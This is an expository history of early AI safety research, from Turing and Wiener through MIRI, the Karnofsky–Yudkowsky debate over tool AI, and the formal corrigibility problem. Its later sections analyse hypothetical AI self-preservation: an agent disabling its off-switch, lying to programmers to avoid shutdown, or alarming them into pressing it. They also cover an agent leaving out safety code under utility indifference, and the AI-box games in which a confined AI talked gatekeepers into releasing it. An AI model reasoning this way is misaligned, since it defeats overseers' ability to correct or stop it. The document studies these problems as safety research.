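# The Early Development of AI Safety Research and the Origins of Mechanistic Interpretability

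## What AI safety research is and the arguments it began with

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers study how these systems go wrong, how to make them pursue the goals their designers or users intend (alignment), and how to find out what a system has learned before people depend on it. The field took shape between about 2000 and the early 2020s, through a small number of organisations, papers and grants. Its founders worried mainly that people might one day build a superintelligence, an intellect much more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field, with goals that nobody had meant to give it. They regarded such a machine as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Experiments on working systems came later, as did mechanistic interpretability, the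 attempt to understand the computations inside a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from data).

### The name and its disputed boundaries

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016; the second author is a joke about Microsoft's software), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer engineer at the University of Louisville, writes that he coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and its short form "AI Safety" in 2010 and presented the idea at a peer-reviewed conference the following year. He claims only the first use in a peer-reviewed publication and credit for making the phrase popular. He allows that others may have used it informally before him, and he cites a 1995 engineering article with "Safe AI" in its title. Before 2010, people who worked on the subject mostly spoke of "machine ethics", which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of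 AI safety* traces to a 1987 magazine article, or of "Friendly AI", the phrase Eliezer Yudkowsky used in his early writings.

Researchers disagree about what the name covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a definition that many researchers would accept if asked, that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On this definition, work on biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and misinformation belongs to the field as fully as work on human extinction. In practice, though, many researchers and organisations keep the term for catastrophes that future systems might cause. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so that research would count only if it used methods such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one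 is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject both restrictions, the first because it leaves out harms that people already suffer, and the second because it would exclude proposals for regulation and the philosophical arguments from which the field grew. They add that the definition matters in practice, because the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, and whom politicians invite as experts.

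This is persuasive as a proposal for how people should use the term, but it fits the history less well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that the catastrophic reading is as old as the phrase. Yampolskiy's paper shows both tendencies. His list of AI failures includes image-tagging software that labelled black people as gorillas and a program for predicting reoffending that "acted racist", but he thinks that once general AI arrives, "hurt feelings will be the least of our concerns".

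The same ambiguity has since appeared in law-making. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Safety in the Blueprint includes protection from discrimination by systems in ordinary use, while in SB 1047 it means preventing mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a system could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that lets different communities work together without agreeing on a definition.

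### The question before there was a field

The worry that machines might displace people is much older than the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then writing on the web forum LessWrong, starts his timeline of the idea with the English novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. Among computer scientists, the idea starts with Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, and admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. About a year later he gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio discussion programme. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage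 people should expect the machines to take control.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained why people would lose control of machines they had built for their own purposes, something Turing had left unexplained. Wiener reasoned from programs that played checkers. The simplest gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, added up the score of each possible move and played the highest. A learning version stopped from time to time to review the record of past games, worked out which weights would have best matched the games won, and played on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

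Wiener worried that a designer who programs in this way loses an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. Because the machine works faster than people do, they may realize too late that they should have switched it off. He also worried that the machine might be given the wrong purpose. If a manager programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production. If a military machine learns from war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, it may win by those rules at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere once the machine is running, they had better be sure "that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later researchers had to some extent reached this position independently. In a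 LessWrong post on Wiener's paper, Jonah Sinick was struck by how strongly it overlapped with the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

The British statistician I. J. Good described how machines might get far ahead of people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. He was hopeful about it, and the paper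 opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By 1970 he was warier. Muehlhauser quotes him explaining that a power switch would not be enough, since the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. Good advised watching the machines' "motivation", as one does with politicians.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) brought Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to a wider audience. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, wrote the essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His evidence was mostly the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also argued against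 the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine a superhuman machine, physically or by rules, and examine its results before using them. Vinge compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the person would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release.

These early texts were not research in the ordinary sense. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond the visionary fringe and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) finds his scepticism reasonable because the texts had neither a formal framework nor observations behind them. Wiener is a partial exception, since he had a working program in mind.

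### The founding argument

In the 2000s Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and a few others rebuilt these warnings as an argument with separate premises. Their framework was the rational agent of economics and decision theory. Such an agent assigns each possible outcome *o* a number *U(o)*, its utility, and takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U(o)*

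In words, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results.

The argument assumes that it is possible to build machines much more capable than people. Some philosophers deny that a machine could ever really think, and Vinge listed their arguments among the reasons the singularity might never come. But the argument for danger depends on what a machine can do, and a machine without inner experience could still plan better than its owners. A more troublesome objection is that such machines are possible but may develop slowly. Good showed at most that a very capable machine could design a better one, not how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress may be gradual. People would then meet each kind of failure in a mild form first and correct it,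 and no single machine would get far ahead of everything else in the world. Vinge himself described a future in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work.

Defenders of the argument answer that slow progress helps only if mild failures resemble severe ones and the people in charge have the time and motive to fix what they find. That seems right, but the objection is still a strong reason to doubt that one machine would take over within days. It does much less to weaken the case for safety research, and arguably strengthens it, because gradual progress gives researchers weaker systems to practise on.

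The next premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. He meant it to counter the comforting idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see the worth of human life and act accordingly. The natural objection is that a mind that understood everything else would surely understand ethics too. Bostrom answers this by defining intelligence, in words that Burden and colleagues quote, as "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general". Skill at finding means does not supply an end, so a machine might understand human ethics perfectly well, as a fact about humans, and have no goal that refers to it. Someone who believes that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them will not accept this. For everyone else the thesis is hard to deny, partly because it is only a claim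 about which combinations are possible, not which are likely.

The third premise links arbitrary goals to dangerous conduct. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, to protect themselves and their goals from interference, and to acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a chess-playing robot, which he said in the published version (Omohundro, 2008) would be dangerous unless its builders were very careful. More computing power would help the robot play. Money for chess books and tutors would also help, he added in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his site Self-Aware Systems. Copies of itself in different places would make the loss of any one copy less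 serious. Bostrom took up the idea as instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate goals.

Suppose a system's expected utility is *V* if it keeps running and zero if someone switches it off, which happens with probability *p*. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected utility of (1 − *p*)*V*. If disabling the switch reduces utility by *c*, disabling it gives *V* − *c*. Disabling it therefore scores higher whenever *pV* is greater than *c*, whether *V* measures games of chess or patients cured. The premise holds for most goals, but the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists some exceptions, such as the goal of using as few resources as possible.

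Bostrom's best-known illustration, from a 2003 paper, combines all three premises. Someone gives a superintelligent machine the task of making as many paperclips as it can. The machine works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and that its overseers would stop it if they could, so it acts, without malice, to prevent them. Setting an upper limit does not obviously help. As Burden and colleagues retell the example, a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly. Each recount makes success slightly more probable, so if the machine values nothing else, it always has a reason to count again, and it ends up turning the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. The example is a deliberate caricature, meant to show that a goal can lead to harm even when nothing in the goal itself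 is harmful.

Real systems might not be agents of this sort. As Burden and colleagues point out, people, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, are not obviously maximising anything, so human-level intelligence, at least, does not require it. Many years after his exchange with Vinge, Drexler proposed that advanced AI could instead be a large collection of separate services. One program translates, another designs circuits, another helps to write better programs, and each finishes a bounded task and stops. Together the services could do everything a superintelligence could, without any one of them having long-range goals in the world. In terms of the inequality above, a program that translates a document and then ends has almost nothing at stake in what happens afterwards, so *V* is close to zero and disabling a switch is never worth the effort.

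The usual reply to Drexler's model is that somebody will join the services up, because an owner who has to pass work from one service to the next will be slower than a competitor who lets a single system run the whole project. Vinge had made much the same point in 1993, when he argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, and that competition would favour the less restricted version. Drexler's model therefore describes a safer way to build AI that people might choose, but does not show that they will.

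Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even if most possible goals would lead to disaster in a capable enough agent, disaster is not necessarily likely. Most possible aeroplane designs have at least one window open in mid-flight, which would kill the passengers. Nobody infers that aeroplanes will probably fly that way, because engineers choose designs that work instead of picking them at random.

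This objection shows that the argument is not a proof, because counting possible goals does not give the probability that a given machine will have a bad one. Defenders can reply that an aeroplane designer can see an open window, whereas the designer of an AI system may have no way of seeing what goal the system has. The strength of that reply depends on how people actually build AI systems.

### How a neural network learns

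A neural network consists of simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives from other units and passes on a result. Every connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. The values that the units take on for a particular input are called activations. Programmers decide how many units there are and how they connect, and set the initial weights at random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, perhaps the opening words of a sentence, and compares the network's output, here a guess at the next word, with the right answer. From the difference it computes a measure of error called the loss. It then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights a little accordingly, and repeats the process with more examples. Nobody writes the inner workings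 by hand because nobody knows how. People recognise a face or continue a sentence without being able to state the rules they follow, and training finds weights that do such tasks without anyone having to state the rules. The result is a list of numbers, billions of them in a large network, and nobody can tell how the network works by reading the list.

This is Wiener's checkers program on a far larger scale, except that his programmer chose the factors to be weighed, whereas a network forms its own. The idea was decades old by the time it became practical. Burden and colleagues date the turning point to 2012, when better hardware made large networks possible. By then most of the founding argument was already in place, and the people who made it had mostly pictured a designer who writes down the wrong goal. A trained network can also learn something its builders did not intend. Yampolskiy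 and Spellchecker repeat a much-told story, of doubtful origin, about a vision system that was supposed to pick out pictures of tanks but learned to tell the backgrounds apart instead. Its builders had checked the results, which looked fine. In terms of Garfinkel's aeroplane analogy, they had chosen among designs without being able to see the windows. The early arguments could not settle whether training in fact tends to produce goals that nobody intended, which has to be tested by experiment.

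### From a topic to a field

By the end of the 1990s, the main worry had been in print for four decades, but hardly anyone did research on it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count any "recognizably cohesive community of researchers engaged in inquiry into a subject matter" as a field. Such a community needs problems definite enough for one person to continue another's work, funding for people to spend their careers on them, and places to publish where others will read and criticize the results.

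Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge all had other work, and they published where they could, on the radio, in *Science* and at a symposium on space technology. In 1970 Good wrote that he hoped for a thorough discussion of the implications and safeguards by 1980, and that "an association for considering it should be started". The nearest thing to one was the extropians' mailing list of 1991, where enthusiasts for radical technology worked through many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky would later publish. According to Muehlhauser, the subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so outsiders could neither cite nor criticise them. Even in 2016, Yampolskiy estimated that only about 100 people worldwide were working fully on AI safety, compared with some 10,000 scientists working to make machines more intelligent.

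The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000, was the first organisation devoted entirely to AI safety. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the institute later explained their purpose in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which begins with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

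## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2012

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute, the first organisation devoted to AI safety, on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). The institute initially planned to build a superintelligence itself. It gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and kept this wording until 2006, according to Timelines Wiki.

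### How the aim changed

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of essays in 2008, in which he gave his younger selves names such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2000". In the late 1990s he had wanted a superintelligence of any kind, as soon as possible. He reasoned that if anything has moral value, a superintelligence would probably discover what it is, and if nothing does, a world in which the machine kills everyone would be no worse than the present one. He assumed that the machine would act on whatever moral truths it found, which contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

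He gave the idea up slowly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, on the site Read the Sequences, he recalls that in 2000 he started to work full-time on how to give an AI a morality, but only as insurance in case life turned out to be meaningless. Calling this a contingency plan let him avoid admitting that his original plan was a mistake. He could concede a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent. Looking back, he thought his reasons for starting hardly mattered, because he was at last thinking about the problem technically. In another essay in the series, he wrote more harshly that nature may still "say 'So what?' and kill you" even if an argument shows that a course of action is the best available.

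These are one man's recollections, and they do not establish when the institute itself changed direction. The purpose stated on its tax forms changed in 2007, Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the focus on existential risk to 2005, and Burden and colleagues find it unclear when the institute stopped trying to speed up the development of advanced AI. The change was also incomplete. In 2012 the institute still hoped to recruit a team that could build a Friendly AI, though by then its main argument for donations was that somebody else might build an unfriendly one first.

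### Friendly AI and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to describe the design features and "cognitive architecture" that a benevolent AI would need. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity and benevolent. He expected that the first machine able to improve itself could gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world", so the outcome would depend on what it chose to do.

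The design does not give the machine a fixed list of rules. As Burden and colleagues describe it, the machine's main goal is to become more Friendly, and it refines its idea of what that means by Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising a probability when new evidence arrives. To take some invented numbers, suppose the machine is 90 per cent sure that a plan is Friendly, and its programmers object. If they would object to 10 per cent of Friendly plans and 90 per cent of unfriendly ones, then

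P(Friendly | objection) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

One objection lowers the machine's confidence to 50 per cent, which gives it a reason to stop and find out more. The same objection would be an obstacle to a machine that maximised a fixed goal.

The proposal leaves open how the machine would know what the programmers' reactions are evidence of. The hypotheses "Friendly plans are those that benefit people" and "Friendly plans are those that programmers do not object to" predict much the same objections during training. A machine that settled on the second could satisfy it by deceiving the programmers, and updating alone would not prevent this. Yudkowsky soon disowned his work from this period, and later told readers to treat anything he had written up to the end of 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name.

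His next proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004), addressed whose values a powerful machine should serve. He proposed that the machine should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". When a patient asks for a drug because she wrongly believes it will cure her, a good doctor acts on her wish for a cure rather than her request for the drug. The machine would have to do something similar for everyone, by modeling what people want now and working out how their wishes would change with more knowledge and reflection. It would act only where the resulting wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and it would have to extrapolate and interpret them as people themselves would want.

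Burden and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky did not say how much agreement would count as coherence, though they add that he meant the proposal as a design philosophy, not a blueprint. People who learn the same facts in a different order may also end up with different wishes, and the definition does not specify which order to use. No ordinary computer could carry out the procedure, which requires predicting the considered wishes of billions of people. Its builders would need a very capable machine that they could trust to do the extrapolation before it had the values that the extrapolation was supposed to supply.

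### Recruiting without a university

The institute had no students and could not grant degrees. Its main researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The institute found people mostly through Yudkowsky's online writing.

The first meeting place was Yudkowsky's mailing list, SL4, named after "shock level four", the top of his scale for how startling people find ideas about future technology. Subscribers debated Friendly AI and whether a machine could do philosophy well enough to correct its makers' ethics. Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim that a confined superintelligence would talk its way out. In three games, in 2002 and 2005, he played the AI and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could refuse to release it. All three gatekeepers let it out, although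 Yudkowsky later reported losing two other games. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell why the gatekeepers gave in, and a handful of volunteers would be weak evidence anyway. By 2012, the third gatekeeper, Carl Shulman, was helping to write the institute's replies to its critics.

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in reasoning. Yudkowsky's posts there led to the forum LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The posts, known as the Sequences, run to more than a million words, and most are about how to think clearly rather than about AI. The institute hoped that people who learned to reason better would also be persuaded by its argument. Yudkowsky's long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* served the same purpose. Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director from November 2011, called it surprisingly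 successful at reaching mathematicians and computer scientists. He had joined as an intern seven months before his appointment.

The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference for a broader public. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists it as annual from 2006 to 2012. Muehlhauser credited the summit with bringing in a donor who joined the board and with bringing in the philosopher David Chalmers, who later wrote two papers on the singularity.

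The best-known donors were Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype. In a dialogue published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn said he valued the Summit as a place to spread these ideas and would like the institute to develop practical tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut a system down if it behaves unexpectedly. Thiel's support is harder to interpret. Holden Karnofsky, who conducted the dialogue with Tallinn, had heard Thiel speak at Summits and thought he wanted faster innovation in general, which fits poorly with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default.

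### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010). In May 2012 he set out his reasons in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which made three objections to the institute's argument and a longer list of complaints about how it was run. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, said that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing".

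Karnofsky's first objection was that an AI designed to be Friendly would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the institute had a formal argument for its design and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. The proof might contain a mistake or use the wrong definition of safety, as often happens in cryptography after decades of practice. The programmers' values might be catastrophic in some way they had not foreseen, or the machine might have the right goal but an inaccurate model of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no experiments before the AI was put into use.

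In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. The proof was meant to show that the machine would keep its goals as it rewrote itself, and most of the difficulty lay in choosing the right thing to prove. He argued that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that careful people would miss something. That is a fair question about the 90 per cent, since Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for it, but it does not answer his point about feedback. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to work on the problem "and there was no penalty for guessing wrong", but Karnofsky was worried about that penalty.

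### Tool AI

Karnofsky thought advanced AI would be safer if built as a tool rather than an agent, and that the institute had ignored this option. Google Maps is a tool in his sense, because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a set of data. An agent then carries out *A*, whereas a tool reports *A* to the user, with its likely consequences and some alternatives. A tool isn't programmed to increase *P* in the world, so deceiving anyone would serve no purpose. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. People could then use it to test ideas about safety by experiment before they built any agent.

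He anticipated the objection that a tool would need to act to collect data, and answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend collecting more. He also addressed the worry that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of competitors. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that security measures would be more useful against such a person.

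Yudkowsky replied that the idea sounded safe only because Karnofsky had described it in English. A program for planning in the real world cannot examine every possible action, so it must search selectively, and what it finds depends on the details of the search. It must also explain its plan. A chess computer's full explanation of why a move is good would be a tree of billions of positions. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users cannot check that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers might tell the machine to choose plans that people will understand and predict correctly, but then it is selecting its words for their effect on the listener. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine tells him that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which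 makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. He argued that people would need experts in Friendly AI even if they decided to build a tool, because working out which designs are safe takes special skills.

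Karnofsky then made his proposal more precise, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would have no code for carrying it out. People would revise the goal until the policy looked safe, carry it out by other means, and repeat. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts by combining a vast number of programs, each of which predicts only the next signal from AIXI's sensors. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as something no person would recognise, so the calculation has no obvious place to look up what happens to people, and AIXI's goals can refer only to its signals. He suggested a smaller version of the problem, which nobody knew how to solve even with unlimited computing power. It is set in the Game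 of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The task is to specify a machine that tries to make gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid, and not merely to receive signals that indicate gliders.

This answers the AIXI proposal well, but it works less well for Google Maps, whose programmers decided in advance what counts as a road. It is much stronger for neural networks, which form their own representations. On the broader question, later language models suggest that each side was partly right. The same model can answer a question or, when connected to other software, carry out a task, so the separation that Karnofsky described is real. But developers connected their models to such software because the results were useful. Muehlhauser had warned of that incentive in 2012, writing that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build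 an agent.

### A scenario with too many conditions

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's work would matter only if the future took a very particular course. He argued that specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also doubted that "intelligent" and "Friendly" were separate properties in practice, since programmers judged a system such as Apple's assistant Siri by whether it helped its users. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

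Muehlhauser replied that the case did not depend on a sudden jump in ability. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, and that research can improve the odds of a good outcome. The institute wanted experts who could judge, among other things, which research would still be relevant later. This broader argument is more plausible, but it makes the institute's task much larger. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky responded that the broader the mission, the more impressive the organisation and its staff needed to be.

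### The institute as an organisation

Karnofsky did not find them impressive. He said the institute had few notable endorsements, published little, and spent most of its time on blog posts and "rationality training" instead of AI. Its supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people, though they had no achievements to show it, and tended to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, over a fifth of its $541,080 budget that year. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument, noting that Yudkowsky did too, and advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later use.

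Muehlhauser conceded most of the complaints about management. He wrote in a comment that before September 2011 the institute had no strategic plan or working donor database and had ignored its accountant's recommendations. *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies* covered much of what was needed to fix these problems. When Muehlhauser arrived as an intern, he had felt uncomfortable asking anyone to donate. By May 2012 the institute had a plan, monthly progress reports and several people watching its bank accounts, and it expected to publish more peer-reviewed work that year than in all previous years combined. It had also won court judgments against the two former employees who took the money. Yudkowsky said he had never claimed to be good at managing people. Muehlhauser responded to the complaint about neglected research by saying that a research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and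 need unusually able mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a movement first to find the money and the mathematicians.

Most of these reforms came before the critique, so Karnofsky cannot be credited with them. The replies did not persuade him at once. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him still questioning Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that October about who did what. Open Philanthropy, the funder he later led, had given the institute more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

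### The new name

At the end of 2012 the institute gave up much of the work Karnofsky had called a distraction. It passed its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company that ran courses on new technology. The transfer of the training was already under way when Karnofsky wrote. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", on the grounds that the movement was now large enough to supply qualified researchers if the institute could afford them.

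The sale also explains why histories disagree about when the institute took its present name. Burden and colleagues give 2012, and Timelines Wiki places the change after that year's Summit. The institute agreed in December 2012 to change its name, to avoid confusion with Singularity University, but did not announce the new one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, until 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and that the new name suited its "shifting priorities toward more technical research". The new website followed on 28 February.

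## MIRI's mathematical research programme, 2013 to 2024

In 2013, after handing over its conference and its rationality training, MIRI turned to full-time mathematical research. Most of this work came to be known as agent foundations. MIRI wanted to establish what an ideal agent would do, and to do so before anyone built a powerful real one. The programme produced definite results, but few AI researchers outside MIRI used them.

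### Why start with an ideal agent

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* divides the work into three challenges. The first is to design an agent that reliably pursues a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. The others are to make the agent tolerant of human error and to give it the right objectives. MIRI concentrated on the first, which offered the most questions people could already work on.

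Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, described the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Researchers imagine designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and look for the obstacles that remain. None remain in chess, because a program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game. Practical chess programs approximate that search. Nobody had a comparable procedure for an agent that acts in the real world. Soares did not expect real AI systems to work by proving theorems, but he argued that a practical shortcut will probably fail if the method it approximates would fail.

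### The shutdown problem

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of trouble. The AI could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggested making the AI indifferent to the outcome.

Five years later he joined Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky in turning this into a formal problem. In *Corrigibility* (2015), they call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. It must let its programmers alter it or switch it off, and must not deceive them. It should repair or report broken safety measures, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

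Soares and colleagues considered two easy answers and rejected both. Programmers might add a penalty for deception, but an agent that still gained from misleading people would look for ways to do so that the penalty didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Programmers might instead leave the agent uncertain about its goal. But an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction, and learn from them what that involves, might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

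In their model, the agent takes a first action, the programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent takes a final action. If the programmers do not press it, the agent's utility is *N*, their first and possibly mistaken attempt to write down their goals. If they do, its utility is *S*, which is highest when it shuts down. The agent should shut down when told to, have no incentive to cause or prevent the button press, and ensure that any agents it builds also obey the button. Otherwise it should maximise *N*.

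To take some invented numbers, suppose that honest work earns the agent 10 if nobody presses the button, and that the programmers will press it with probability 0.5. The agent could reassure them with a lie, which reduces the probability to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. Either trick takes effort, so the agent then earns only 9 if it keeps running. The expected utility of honest work is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *S*, and the same sum for the other actions gives:

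| First action | *S* = 0 | *S* = 10 | *S* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Lie to the programmers | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Alarm the programmers | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

When shutdown is worth nothing, the agent lies to stay on. When shutdown is worth 20, it alarms the programmers so that they will switch it off, and it might do serious harm if milder methods failed. Honest work scores highest only if *S*, the value of shutdown, lies between 7.75 and 10.25. If the tricks lower the agent's score by 0.1 instead of 1, that range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025.

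None of this is specific to AI. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that a gambler who maximises expected winnings will often accept a smaller consolation prize for better odds of winning the main prize.

Some philosophers would deliberately choose a high value for shutdown. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends building AI that aims to be shut down, because a machine that escaped human control would switch itself off and do no harm. He thinks the danger of manipulation is not so serious. That is plausible for a machine that can reach its own shutdown button, but one that cannot would still have a reason to alarm people into pressing it.

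Setting *S* to 10 works in the table because both outcomes are then worth the same. But an agent's prospects change. If it starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, it has more to lose from shutdown and a reason to prevent it. Armstrong's method, utility indifference, therefore adds a correction to *S* that depends on the first action *a*:

f(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

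E means the expected value. The first term adds the value the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second cancels the value it expected from shutting down. After any first action, the agent now expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so the probability of a press no longer affects its choice. Lying and causing alarm each score 9, and honest work scores 10. The agent still shuts down when told to, because the correction is the same whatever it does next.

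The method fails in two ways. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Including code that stops the machines when someone presses the button would reduce the agent's utility from 10 to 9.99. Without that code, the machines would keep running dangerously after the agent had shut down, an outcome for which *S* is −1,000. But the correction brings the agent's utility back to 10, since −1,000 + (10 + 1,000) = 10, so the agent leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so however small the gain and however terrible the result.

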